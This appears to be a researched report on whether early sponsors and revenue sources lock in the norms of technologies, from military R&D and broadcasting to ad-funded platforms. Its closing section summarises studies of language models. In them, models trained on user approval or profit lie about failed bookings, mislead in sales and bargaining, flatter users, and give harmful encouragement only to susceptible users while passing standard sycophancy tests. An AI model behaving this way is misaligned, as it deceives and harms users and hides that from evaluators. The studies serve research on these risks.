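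Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks grew rapidly after one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points in 2012, while work on other methods stagnated. This fits the definition of lock-in, because a single researcher who ignores the benchmarks risks having papers rejected, even if many colleagues would also prefer broader tests.

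But neural networks also worked extremely well, and researchers would have adopted them under many other measures of progress. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks reward accuracy, which large neural networks are good at, and the networks are so hard to interpret that researchers have few other ways to judge them. The norm therefore persists partly because of a technology that arrived long after DARPA's first contest.

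The translation tasks that researchers worked on changed with the customer. American intelligence agencies mostly wanted to translate foreign languages into English, while software companies also needed to translate from English because they hoped to sell products abroad. When the companies became more important, research broadened to meet their needs, and the companies scored it in much the same way.

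### A face dataset that outlived its purpose

The Department of Defense's counterdrug office ran the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme from 1993 to 1998, at a cost of more than $6.5 million. According to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history by the US standards institute NIST, the programme was meant to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff do their jobs.

Before FERET, researchers usually tested their face-recognition programs on their own photographs of fewer than 50 people and often reported recognition rates above 95 per cent, so nobody could tell which program was best. FERET's organisers photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions and collected 14,126 images, including some of the same person taken more than two years apart. They gave developers part of the collection and kept the rest for tests. In the final test, in September 1996, each program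 compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, making about 12.7 million comparisons.

FERET's data and testing method outlasted the programme. More than 100 outside groups received the development images, and NIST still offers a colour version to researchers. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that Jonathon Phillips, the scientist who had run FERET's evaluations, was testing products from 14 companies that year under the USA Patriot Act. FERET had begun as part of the war on drugs and had become part of the response to the attacks of September 2001.

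FERET shows how a data pipeline can continue after its purpose changes, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. The later sponsor was still the government and wanted to identify people, as before. Developers could also easily replace the photographs. *About Face* (2021), a survey of 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, counted about 145 million images, roughly 10,000 times as many as FERET had. The shared testing method was more valuable than the photographs, because companies and agencies needed results they could compare.

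### Whether military money distorted research

Historians of physics have debated a broader version of this question for decades. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman examined American physics between 1940 and 1960, when the armed forces paid for much of it. He argued that physicists believed they were following their own interests while the military steered the field towards techniques and devices it could use. One example is the maser, a forerunner of the laser, which Charles Townes developed at a Columbia University laboratory with military funding.

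In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles disputed the claim that money had distorted physics. To support that claim, a historian would have to know what physics would have looked like without the money, and Kevles saw no reason to think that physics had one true course to stray from. Physicists had also helped to shape the government's plans, so they weren't simply its instruments.

Kevles is right that "distortion" needs a standard of comparison, but Forman's narrower claim that military money changed which questions physicists studied doesn't. It could be true even if no other set of questions was more natural. Such a change in research would not by itself establish a lasting norm. Physicists and engineers soon used lasers in surgery, telephone cables and music players, so the device's military origin did not tie it to military purposes.

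Early AI research gives another reason not to read too much into a sponsor's stated aims. In the 1970s researchers had to justify their work in military terms, although one of them, Edward Feigenbaum, recalled that what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". Koch and Peterson report that DARPA's staff found these attempts so poor that they wrote the justifications themselves, which the researchers never saw. The official paperwork therefore makes the research look much more military than it was.

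In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) study more recent calls for research proposals. They assembled 7,187 grant documents that the Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023, and used text-analysis software to choose which to read closely. They found that calls for "basic research", which supposedly has no particular application, often mention military applications. A 2024 fellowship call is for "blue sky" research, but the research should relate to long-term national security needs. In another call, the Army suggests that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

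Widder and colleagues argue that such language teaches applicants to think about their research as the department does, and that the label "basic" lets them avoid moral questions about its use. The first claim is plausible, since applicants want to win funding. But a call describes what an agency hopes to fund, and is weak evidence of what researchers did with the money. Widder and colleagues describe their reading as indicative rather than comprehensive. They also think that researchers' interests in turn shape what the department asks for.

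We can't tell from the calls whether military norms would persist without military money, because the money never stopped. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department.

### Surveillance and computer vision

The largest study of what such research leads to covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; later version in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained certain indicator words.

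Among papers cited in patents, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, while the number cited only in other patents changed much less. The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In the 2025 version of the study, 90 per cent of those papers and 86 per cent of those patents extracted data about people, according to a Nature Asia press summary (2025).

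The 79 per cent figure covers only papers that patents cite, and a patent may list surveillance among many possible uses that nobody ever pursues. Extracting data about people is also a broad category, which includes both a car that detects pedestrians so it can brake and a camera that follows someone through a shop.

Kalluri and colleagues trace computer vision to military work on identifying targets and gathering intelligence, and suggest that this history shaped the field. In their data, the share of surveillance uses rose over two decades, as cameras became cheap and companies gained many more reasons to analyse pictures of people. That doesn't fit very well with the idea that early military money simply fixed the field's direction, in which case we would expect the share to start high and then stay high or slowly fall. Early datasets such as FERET may have made faces easier to study,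 but present demand explains the rise at least as well. A comparison with a branch of computer vision that had no early military sponsor would help to separate the two explanations.

### Why some military choices lasted

Military choices lasted longest where later buyers had to share expensive infrastructure built around those choices. An electricity company could not independently choose a gas-cooled reactor, because it needed a supplier, trained operators, a fuel industry and a regulator who understood the design, and all of these had developed around light-water reactors. By contrast, a workshop owner could let machinists write programs as soon as a suitable controller was cheap enough, whatever other workshops did.

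How closely the sponsor directed the work also mattered. The Navy needed a reactor that fitted inside a submarine, and DARPA's managers in the 1980s chose both the task and how to score it, so engineers had to build the sponsor's requirements into the work. Licklider and his successors mostly chose which people to fund, and the ARPANET's users were free to follow their own habits.

Benchmarks lasted for a different reason. Few later sponsors wanted to drop them, because universities, companies and armies can all use a ranked list of results. A practice that suits so many customers could last for decades even if it were easy to abandon.

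In these histories, technical choices lasted longer than rules about how people worked. Civilian reactors kept the Navy's coolant and machine tools kept the Air Force's numerical codes, but civilian engineers did not have to adopt military secrecy, and workshops did not have to take programming away from machinists. Later employers, unions and agencies could change these rules without rebuilding the technology.

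The pattern comes from a small and favourable sample, because historians mostly study military technologies that became important to civilians. But the US government also spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. No airline ever bought a nuclear aircraft, so any norms the programme developed could not carry over to civilian aviation.

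## Media and internet platforms funded by advertising

Advertisers will pay for almost anything that attracts people's attention, whereas the US Navy needed one particular kind of reactor. Because advertisers can keep funding a medium for decades, it is hard to tell whether a practice survives out of habit or because it is still profitable. Radio is a useful comparison because the United States and Britain both began regular broadcasting in the early 1920s and soon funded it in different ways.

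### Radio in the United States and Britain

In both countries, companies that made radio sets ran many of the first stations, to give people a reason to buy the sets. White explains in *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* that nobody had a practical way to limit a broadcast to particular receivers, so stations could not easily charge their listeners. Most American programmes during the 1922 broadcasting boom carried no advertising.

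The telephone company AT&T tried "toll broadcasting", in which anyone could pay to speak on its station, much as they would pay for a call. On 28 August 1922 its New York station, WEAF, broadcast a ten-minute talk promoting new apartments in Queens, for which the developer paid $50. Sales seem to have started slowly. WEAF had sold only $550 of airtime by October, according to Yellowstone Public Radio (2012), and Old Time Radio Researchers' *From Hawthorne to Hard-Sell* also says that the first paid broadcast didn't bring a flood of others. The Saturday Evening Post's *Making Radio Pay* (2024), however, describes the idea as immediately popular with local businesses.

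AT&T's rules on radio advertising did not last. An initial ban on all but the most indirect advertising eventually disappeared, according to the website United States Early Radio History. AT&T also claimed the sole right to sell radio advertising, according to Macmillan's *The RCA Partnership Unravels*, but it sold WEAF to the National Broadcasting Company in 1926. Other stations kept selling airtime without AT&T's early restrictions.

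In Britain, radio manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company in October 1922. Owners of radio sets had to buy a licence for ten shillings a year, and the Post Office passed half the money to the company. In 1927 the government replaced the company with a public corporation, today's BBC, and kept the licence fee. The legal duty to pay raised money for broadcasting even though stations could not stop people who hadn't paid from listening.

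Both systems survived attempts to change them. In 1934 the US Senate voted down a proposal to reserve a quarter of broadcasting channels for non-profit stations. In 1986 a committee appointed by Margaret Thatcher's government and led by the economist Alan Peacock considered putting advertising on the BBC and advised against it.

In both Britain and the United States, some later broadcasters departed from the original funding model. When commercial television began in Britain in 1955 and commercial local radio in 1973, the new companies sold advertising. In the United States, some companies, such as HBO from 1972, sold subscriptions once cable let them restrict programmes to paying customers. American radio had therefore relied on advertising partly because the early technology ruled out subscriptions.

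The BBC is the better example of a fixed norm, since it still carries no advertising at home while its rivals do. But the norm persists mostly because of law, and the government could choose another source of money each time it renews the BBC's charter, which it has to do about every ten years.

It may do so soon. S&P Global (2026) estimates that only about 82 per cent of British households pay the licence fee. Cord Busters' *TV licence faces shakeup BBC charter review* gives the fee as £174.50 a year when the latest consultation opened. A minister told a UK Parliament committee that governments had frozen it more often than not over the past 15 years or so. Meier (2026) reports in *BBC Urges Government to Modernise Funding Model* that the BBC's annual report calls the present system "no longer sustainable".

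The BBC's current charter expires in December 2027, according to the UK government. C21Media's *UK government's green paper suggests changes to BBC funding model* lists options from a few targeted advertisements online to full advertising on every BBC service, and the government has not ruled out keeping the licence fee. A single government decision could end a funding rule that has lasted a century.

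### Google's search advertising

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were doctoral students at Stanford when they described their search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

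For example, a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A company that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to its name, which it would not have needed if the search engine had worked better.

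Brin and Page thought users would punish a search engine for blatant favouritism. OpenText, which reportedly sold places at the top of its results, had caused an uproar and was no longer a serious competitor. Brin and Page worried more about small biases that nobody could detect, and wanted at least one competitive search engine to remain transparent and academic.

Google started selling advertising about two years later. By then it was a company with investors, the market for internet shares had collapsed, and its main income came from supplying search results to other websites. Its AdWords programme opened in October 2000 and charged advertisers each time their advertisement appeared. In February 2002 Google introduced a version that auctioned advertising places and charged for each click.

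A rival called GoTo, later Overture, already ran such auctions and gave the best place to the highest bidder. Google also considered how often people clicked on each advertisement. Suppose a shoe shop bids $1 a click and one person in 100 clicks on its advertisement, while a running club bids 40 cents and five people in 100 click. For every 100 appearances, the shop's bid is worth $1 to Google and the club's is worth $2, so the club gets the better place. This partly answered Brin and Page's objection, because advertisers had to bid much more for a good place if few people clicked on their advertisements.

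The auction also gave Google a new use for its data. In the 1998 prototype, "trusted" users could rate search results, and the designers used the saved ratings to test changes to the ranking. Google later logged ordinary users' searches and clicks, which helped engineers improve the results. After 2002, the same logs helped predict which advertisements people would click on, so more data meant more income. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff treats this reuse of data as the start of a new economic system that spread to much of the internet.

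Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. Its founders had opposed advertising for only about two years, so in this case the first large source of income had more influence than the founders' ideas. In the Stanford study of young firms, by contrast, founders' ideas about employees often lasted for many years.

Their prediction was partly right. Google labelled its advertisements and did not sell places in the ordinary results, so it avoided OpenText's mistake. But when Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he cited a 2020 study in which the company concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. Competition was therefore too weak to deter Google from making its results worse, though the study doesn't show that Google did so.

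Clicks remain central to the business. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, which defines paid clicks as "engagement by users". In the third quarter of 2026, clicks on Google's own services rose by 8 per cent and the average price of a click rose by 4 per cent. The combined increase is about 12 per cent (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12), which matches the growth in search revenue reported in Keys (2026), *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*.

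### How the model spread to Facebook

Facebook hired Sheryl Sandberg as chief operating officer in March 2008. She had run online sales at Google, and other people from Google's advertising business followed her. Facebook's advertising auction came to work much like Google's, combining an advertiser's bid with a prediction of whether a particular user would respond.

Google knew what people were searching for at that moment, while Facebook knew their age, friends and interests. From 2010, other websites could display Facebook's "Like" button, which also let Facebook see which of those pages its users visited. From 2012, advertisers could upload lists of their customers and reach them on Facebook. In 2014 the company said it would start using people's activity on other websites to choose which advertisements to show them.

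Facebook had sold advertisements since its first year, and Microsoft had been selling banner advertising on the site since 2006, before Sandberg arrived from Google. She probably affected how quickly and how well Facebook built its advertising business more than whether it built one. In this respect she seems to differ from the scientists who founded medical firms and brought the habits of university laboratories with them.

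ByteDance, which Zhang Yiming founded in Beijing in 2012, had no Google executive in charge, but it also chose advertising and ranked items by how likely people were to engage with them. That suggests the model was attractive in itself. However, ByteDance's choice was not completely independent. By 2012, advertisers had already organised staff, software and budgets around clicks and views, so a company that wanted their money had good reason to offer the same measures.

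### What the ranking systems maximise

Both Google and Facebook have repeatedly changed what their ranking systems are designed to maximise. YouTube, which Google bought in 2006, at first recommended videos that people were likely to click on. Video makers responded with misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer. Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer there, later wrote that views immediately dropped by 20 per cent.

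Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people sometimes watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube therefore started asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time people spent on videos they rated highly. It can't survey every viewer about every video, so it trains a model on the survey answers to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched.

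Each target can lead to a different choice. Suppose YouTube shows each of three videos to 100 people:

| | Clicks | Minutes each viewer watches | Total minutes | Share of minutes viewers rate highly | Highly rated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading headline | 20 | 1 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Angry argument | 8 | 10 | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Cookery lesson | 5 | 8 | 40 | 90% | 36 |

A system that maximises clicks recommends a misleading headline, one that maximises watch time recommends an argument, and one that maximises the minutes viewers rate highly in surveys recommends a cookery lesson. YouTube combines these and other signals, so surveys did not entirely replace watch time.

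Facebook made a similar change in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 describe a scoring system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

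The documents also suggest a commercial motive, since Facebook's staff had worried that people were posting and commenting less. The new scores rewarded posts that started arguments. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had begun to publish more attacks on opponents because those posts now did better.

Facebook could have corrected some of this quite easily. In 2020 it cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before, according to documents the *Washington Post* described in 2021. Other corrections conflicted with the target. According to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend one of them if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

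By 2022 Facebook was changing direction again, showing many more videos from strangers, largely because TikTok, ByteDance's video app, was taking its users' time. Advertising provided nearly all of Facebook's revenue throughout, but none of these targets became permanent. The data pipelines made them easier to change, because the companies had recorded clicks, comments and viewing times before deciding which to reward. All the targets still had to keep enough people coming back to see advertisements.

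### Experiments on engagement ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how ranking posts for engagement changes a feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

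The table gives the differences in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means that the average post in the ranked feed scores higher than about 59 per cent of posts in the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.75 means that it scores higher than about 77 per cent.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
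| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

People liked Twitter's ranked feed slightly better overall but liked its political posts less. The company's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

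Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what each person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan, but mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Ranking posts by stated preferences instead of engagement would therefore reduce angry and partisan content, but might further limit people's exposure to opposing views.

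The audit captured each feed only once, and the rearranged feed could draw on only about 20 posts per person. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking may also have affected the chronological feed used for comparison, since it influences whom people follow and what others write. If writers have learned to be angrier because anger spreads, both feeds will contain more angry posts.

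A larger experiment tested whether ranking changes people's attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election, and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including how they felt about the other party, did not change measurably.

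This doesn't contradict the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a post, while Guess and colleagues asked about their general attitudes weeks later. Facebook had also adopted emergency measures around the election, so its ranking was not entirely normal. As Milli and colleagues point out, an experiment on a small share of users' feeds cannot show how the platform would develop if everyone's feed changed.

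Another experiment suggests that a ranking system may keep affecting users after a company drops it. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

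None of these studies varied how the platform earned its money, so they show what engagement ranking does but not whether a platform without advertising would have chosen it.

### When the money or the rules changed

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has never had to operate without advertisers. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 98 per cent of the $64.60 billion total. We therefore can't yet say whether anything Meta does to please advertisers would continue without them.

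Advertising's share of Google's revenue has fallen from 99 per cent in 2005 to 64 per cent. Keys puts Alphabet's advertising revenue for the same quarter of 2026 at $82.01 billion, out of total revenue of $127.6 billion. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, doubled its revenue in a year to $30.71 billion.

As paying businesses became important customers, they led Google to end a Gmail norm that had come from advertising, even though advertising still supplied most of its income. From 2004 Google scanned the contents of people's emails to choose advertisements for them. It did not do this to businesses that paid for its office software, but many of them worried that it did. In 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the contents of free accounts for this purpose too. It could give up the practice fairly easily because it had plenty of other data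 for choosing advertisements.

Apple forced a bigger change on Meta in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Its revenue fell by 1 per cent that year, though competition from TikTok and a strong dollar also contributed. It rose by 16 per cent in 2023.

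Meta adapted by relying more on data about what people did inside its own apps and using machine learning to fill the gaps. Most of the cost seems to have been temporary. Tracking people across other apps was therefore useful but replaceable, and Meta kept its larger aim of showing each person the advertisements they were most likely to respond to.

European regulators challenged that aim more directly, with less success. The European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Facebook then argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it didn't need their separate consent. Ireland's regulator rejected this argument in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta next claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data, but that July the EU's highest court ruled that this didn't remove the need for consent.

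In November 2023 Meta offered Europeans a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying about €10 a month on the web. The European Commission fined it another €200 million over that choice in 2025. Meta, which had defended personalised advertising for more than seven years, agreed to offer a version with less personalised ads from January 2026.

The financial incentive explains such resistance well enough without lock-in. Personalised advertisements sell for more, and the Irish fine was less than Meta earned in Europe in a week. A company with no history of personalised advertising would have the same reason to start. Larger penalties could change companies' decisions. Xinhua reports that Meta set aside $9.89 billion for a settlement with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health, but that is only about two weeks of its advertising revenue.

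Netflix is a helpful comparison because it long avoided advertising. It had sold subscriptions since 1999, and its co-founder Reed Hastings often spoke against advertising. In early 2022 it lost subscribers for the first time in more than a decade, and that November it introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements. Advertising brought in more than $1.5 billion in 2025, still only about 3 per cent of its revenue.

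Netflix also tried to keep people watching long before it had advertisers. In 2012 it began to play the next episode automatically, and in 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said that the company competed with sleep. People who watch a lot are less likely to cancel, so a subscription business also has a reason to increase viewing. This weakens the argument that advertising alone leads companies to maximise engagement. However, subscribers who watch more cost more to serve but pay the same each month, so the incentive is probably weaker for those who are sure to renew.

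WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, objected more strongly to advertising. Both had worked at Yahoo, and in 2012 they published an explanation of why their messaging app would not sell advertisements. It charged some users a dollar a year instead. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 and ended the fee in 2016. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after disagreements with Facebook over how to make money from the app. WhatsApp announced advertisements in June 2025, in a part of the app separate from people's chats.

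The WhatsApp founders' rule against advertising lasted eleven years under an owner that earned nearly all its money from ads. It ended well after the founders had left, which fits the Stanford finding that firms change their blueprints most often under new leaders. WhatsApp's encryption has lasted longer. It prevents the company from reading messages, and WhatsApp does not use their contents to choose advertisements. Removing the encryption would be much harder than adding advertisements, because many people chose the app for its privacy.

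Netflix and WhatsApp both started without advertising and adopted it later, Netflix when its growth slowed and WhatsApp after its ownership changed. This is evidence against the idea that a company's first source of income settles its norms. If companies that started without advertising end up selling it, early history isn't needed to explain why Google and Meta still do.

### American newspapers and political parties

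In all these cases advertising either stayed important or arrived late. In nineteenth-century American newspapers, advertising displaced an earlier source of money, and this seems to have improved a norm. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2009) covers 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885, when most were officially attached to the Republican or Democratic party.

Political parties rewarded loyal newspapers. Local governments had to publish new laws in the press, and the politicians in charge chose which newspapers to pay. A Brooklyn ordinance set aside up to $100,000 for four official party newspapers. Party newspapers also got better access to political meetings, and loyal members were expected to subscribe. In return, the parties restricted what editors could print. An "independent" newspaper could still be biased, but no party controlled its news.

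Petrova found that newspapers were more likely to be independent where each reader was worth more to advertisers, as we would expect if advertising paid for independence. When local advertising rates per reader were one standard deviation higher, a newspaper was between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. New newspapers were also more likely to start as independents where rates were higher. Rising rates could explain about a third of the growth in independent newspapers between 1881 and 1886.

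Richer towns might have wanted independent newspapers anyway, so Petrova also used local rules on outdoor advertising in Massachusetts. Towns had introduced these rules after a scandal in 1873, when a medicine company painted its slogan on a rock near Niagara Falls. The rules had no obvious connection to party politics, but they made newspapers more attractive to advertisers. This method gave effects in the same direction, but at 44 to 73 percentage points they are too large to take literally. Petrova (2011), the published version, also used the timing of large changes in advertising rates.

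Among weekly newspapers, which made up about 90 per cent of the sample, independents had smaller circulations than party newspapers. Advertising may have helped newspapers become independent simply by giving editors who wanted to speak freely the money to do without a party's support.

In Petrova's data, 280 existing newspapers switched from a party affiliation to independence, and 259 switched the other way. The growth of the independent press must therefore have come mostly from newspapers opening and closing. This resembles the pattern among American chipmakers, where firms founded after the customers changed differed from those founded before.

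The old norm of party affiliation also faded slowly. About half of American daily newspapers still had a formal party affiliation in the 1920s, decades after advertising had become a major source of income. Habit may explain some of that delay, but politicians were still giving printing contracts to loyal newspapers. Petrova found fewer independent newspapers in county capitals, where such contracts were most common, even though advertising rates there were higher. New newspapers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year.

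Advertisers later put pressure on the press too. Kenneth Warner and colleagues (1992) examined how 99 American magazines covered the dangers of smoking over 25 years. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette advertisements had about a 12 per cent chance of publishing an article on the subject, compared with about 8 per cent for a magazine that carried them. Among women's magazines, the figures were 11 and 5 per cent.

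## Training experiments with language models

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison with language models than with magazines, because they can copy a model, train the copy for a commercial target and compare it with the original. Magazines that carried cigarette advertisements probably differed from those that didn't in other ways too. Researchers have also tested whether the effects of early training survive later training, and whether one model's traits can pass to another through data.

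### Training for a commercial target

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, voters and social-media users. Both have about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles.

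For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies and chose between the versions as each person. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

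After training on 1,024 items per task, the models wrote messages about 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statement is populist | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
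| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Training mostly made the models more persuasive. Llama's new sales pitches beat its old ones in about 56 per cent of simulated contests, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56 per cent. Four of the five problems became more common in both models. The fifth, disinformation in posts, nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama, although Llama's posts had also become more popular.

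El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 per cent rise in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise also comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of Llama's pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54 per cent of the pitches both before and after training. The rise in Qwen's false posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, is much better supported because it appeared in all three checks.

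Some results changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18 and 19 per cent, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training another copy on versions picked at random would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from extra training of any kind.

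In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to haggle over goods such as rice and soap, with profit itself as the target. The model got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the seller became aggressive, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained models did.

The untrained models weren't very honest either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 4 means complete openness even against the agent's own interest. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' price limits and the other side did not. Training for profit therefore strengthened a tendency that models already had, at least in bargaining.

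Training a chatbot on user approval can teach it to lie, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking fails. If it reports the failure, 30 per cent of users give it a thumbs-up. If it claims success, 90 per cent of the users who don't discover the truth before rating it give a thumbs-up, and none of the others do. Lying then earns more approval than honesty whenever fewer than two-thirds of users discover the truth in time. Many would find out only at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

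*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was lying about failed bookings. In other conversations, it agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or theft.

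A model can learn bad behaviour even when only a few users reward it. In one experiment, the researchers set up conversations resembling therapy so that only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

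The problem has also occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Real users may still be harder to fool than simulated ones, since they can check facts and change their minds later.

### How well early training survives

These experiments ended while the commercial target was still in place, so they don't show whether the habits would outlast it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when later training teaches a model different behaviour. They argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

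Their explanation compares a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on each spring, so a stiff one stretches less than a weak one. In the theory, a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness. If further training disturbs the model, then

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same amount for every dataset.

If a model learned from a million documents in pre-training and a thousand chosen answers in post-training, a little further training would disturb its fit to the answers about a thousand times as much as its fit to the documents. This estimate is rough because the theory assumes the model learned all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

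In the first of two tests of elasticity, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on sets of instructions, factual questions or safe answers, and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier one's answers. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, while the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is modest evidence for elasticity, because the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

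The second test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

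Elasticity implies that later training in the opposite direction should quickly remove a commercial habit that a developer adds in post-training, while a habit that is common in the pre-training text should be harder to remove. The first customers of AI would therefore have their most lasting effect on models by changing the text of millions of web pages, which is harder than changing how one company scores its chatbot.

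Sycophancy seems to have roots in both stages. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they added a claim to the question, such as "I think the answer is B". In another they objected to the model's answer without giving a reason.

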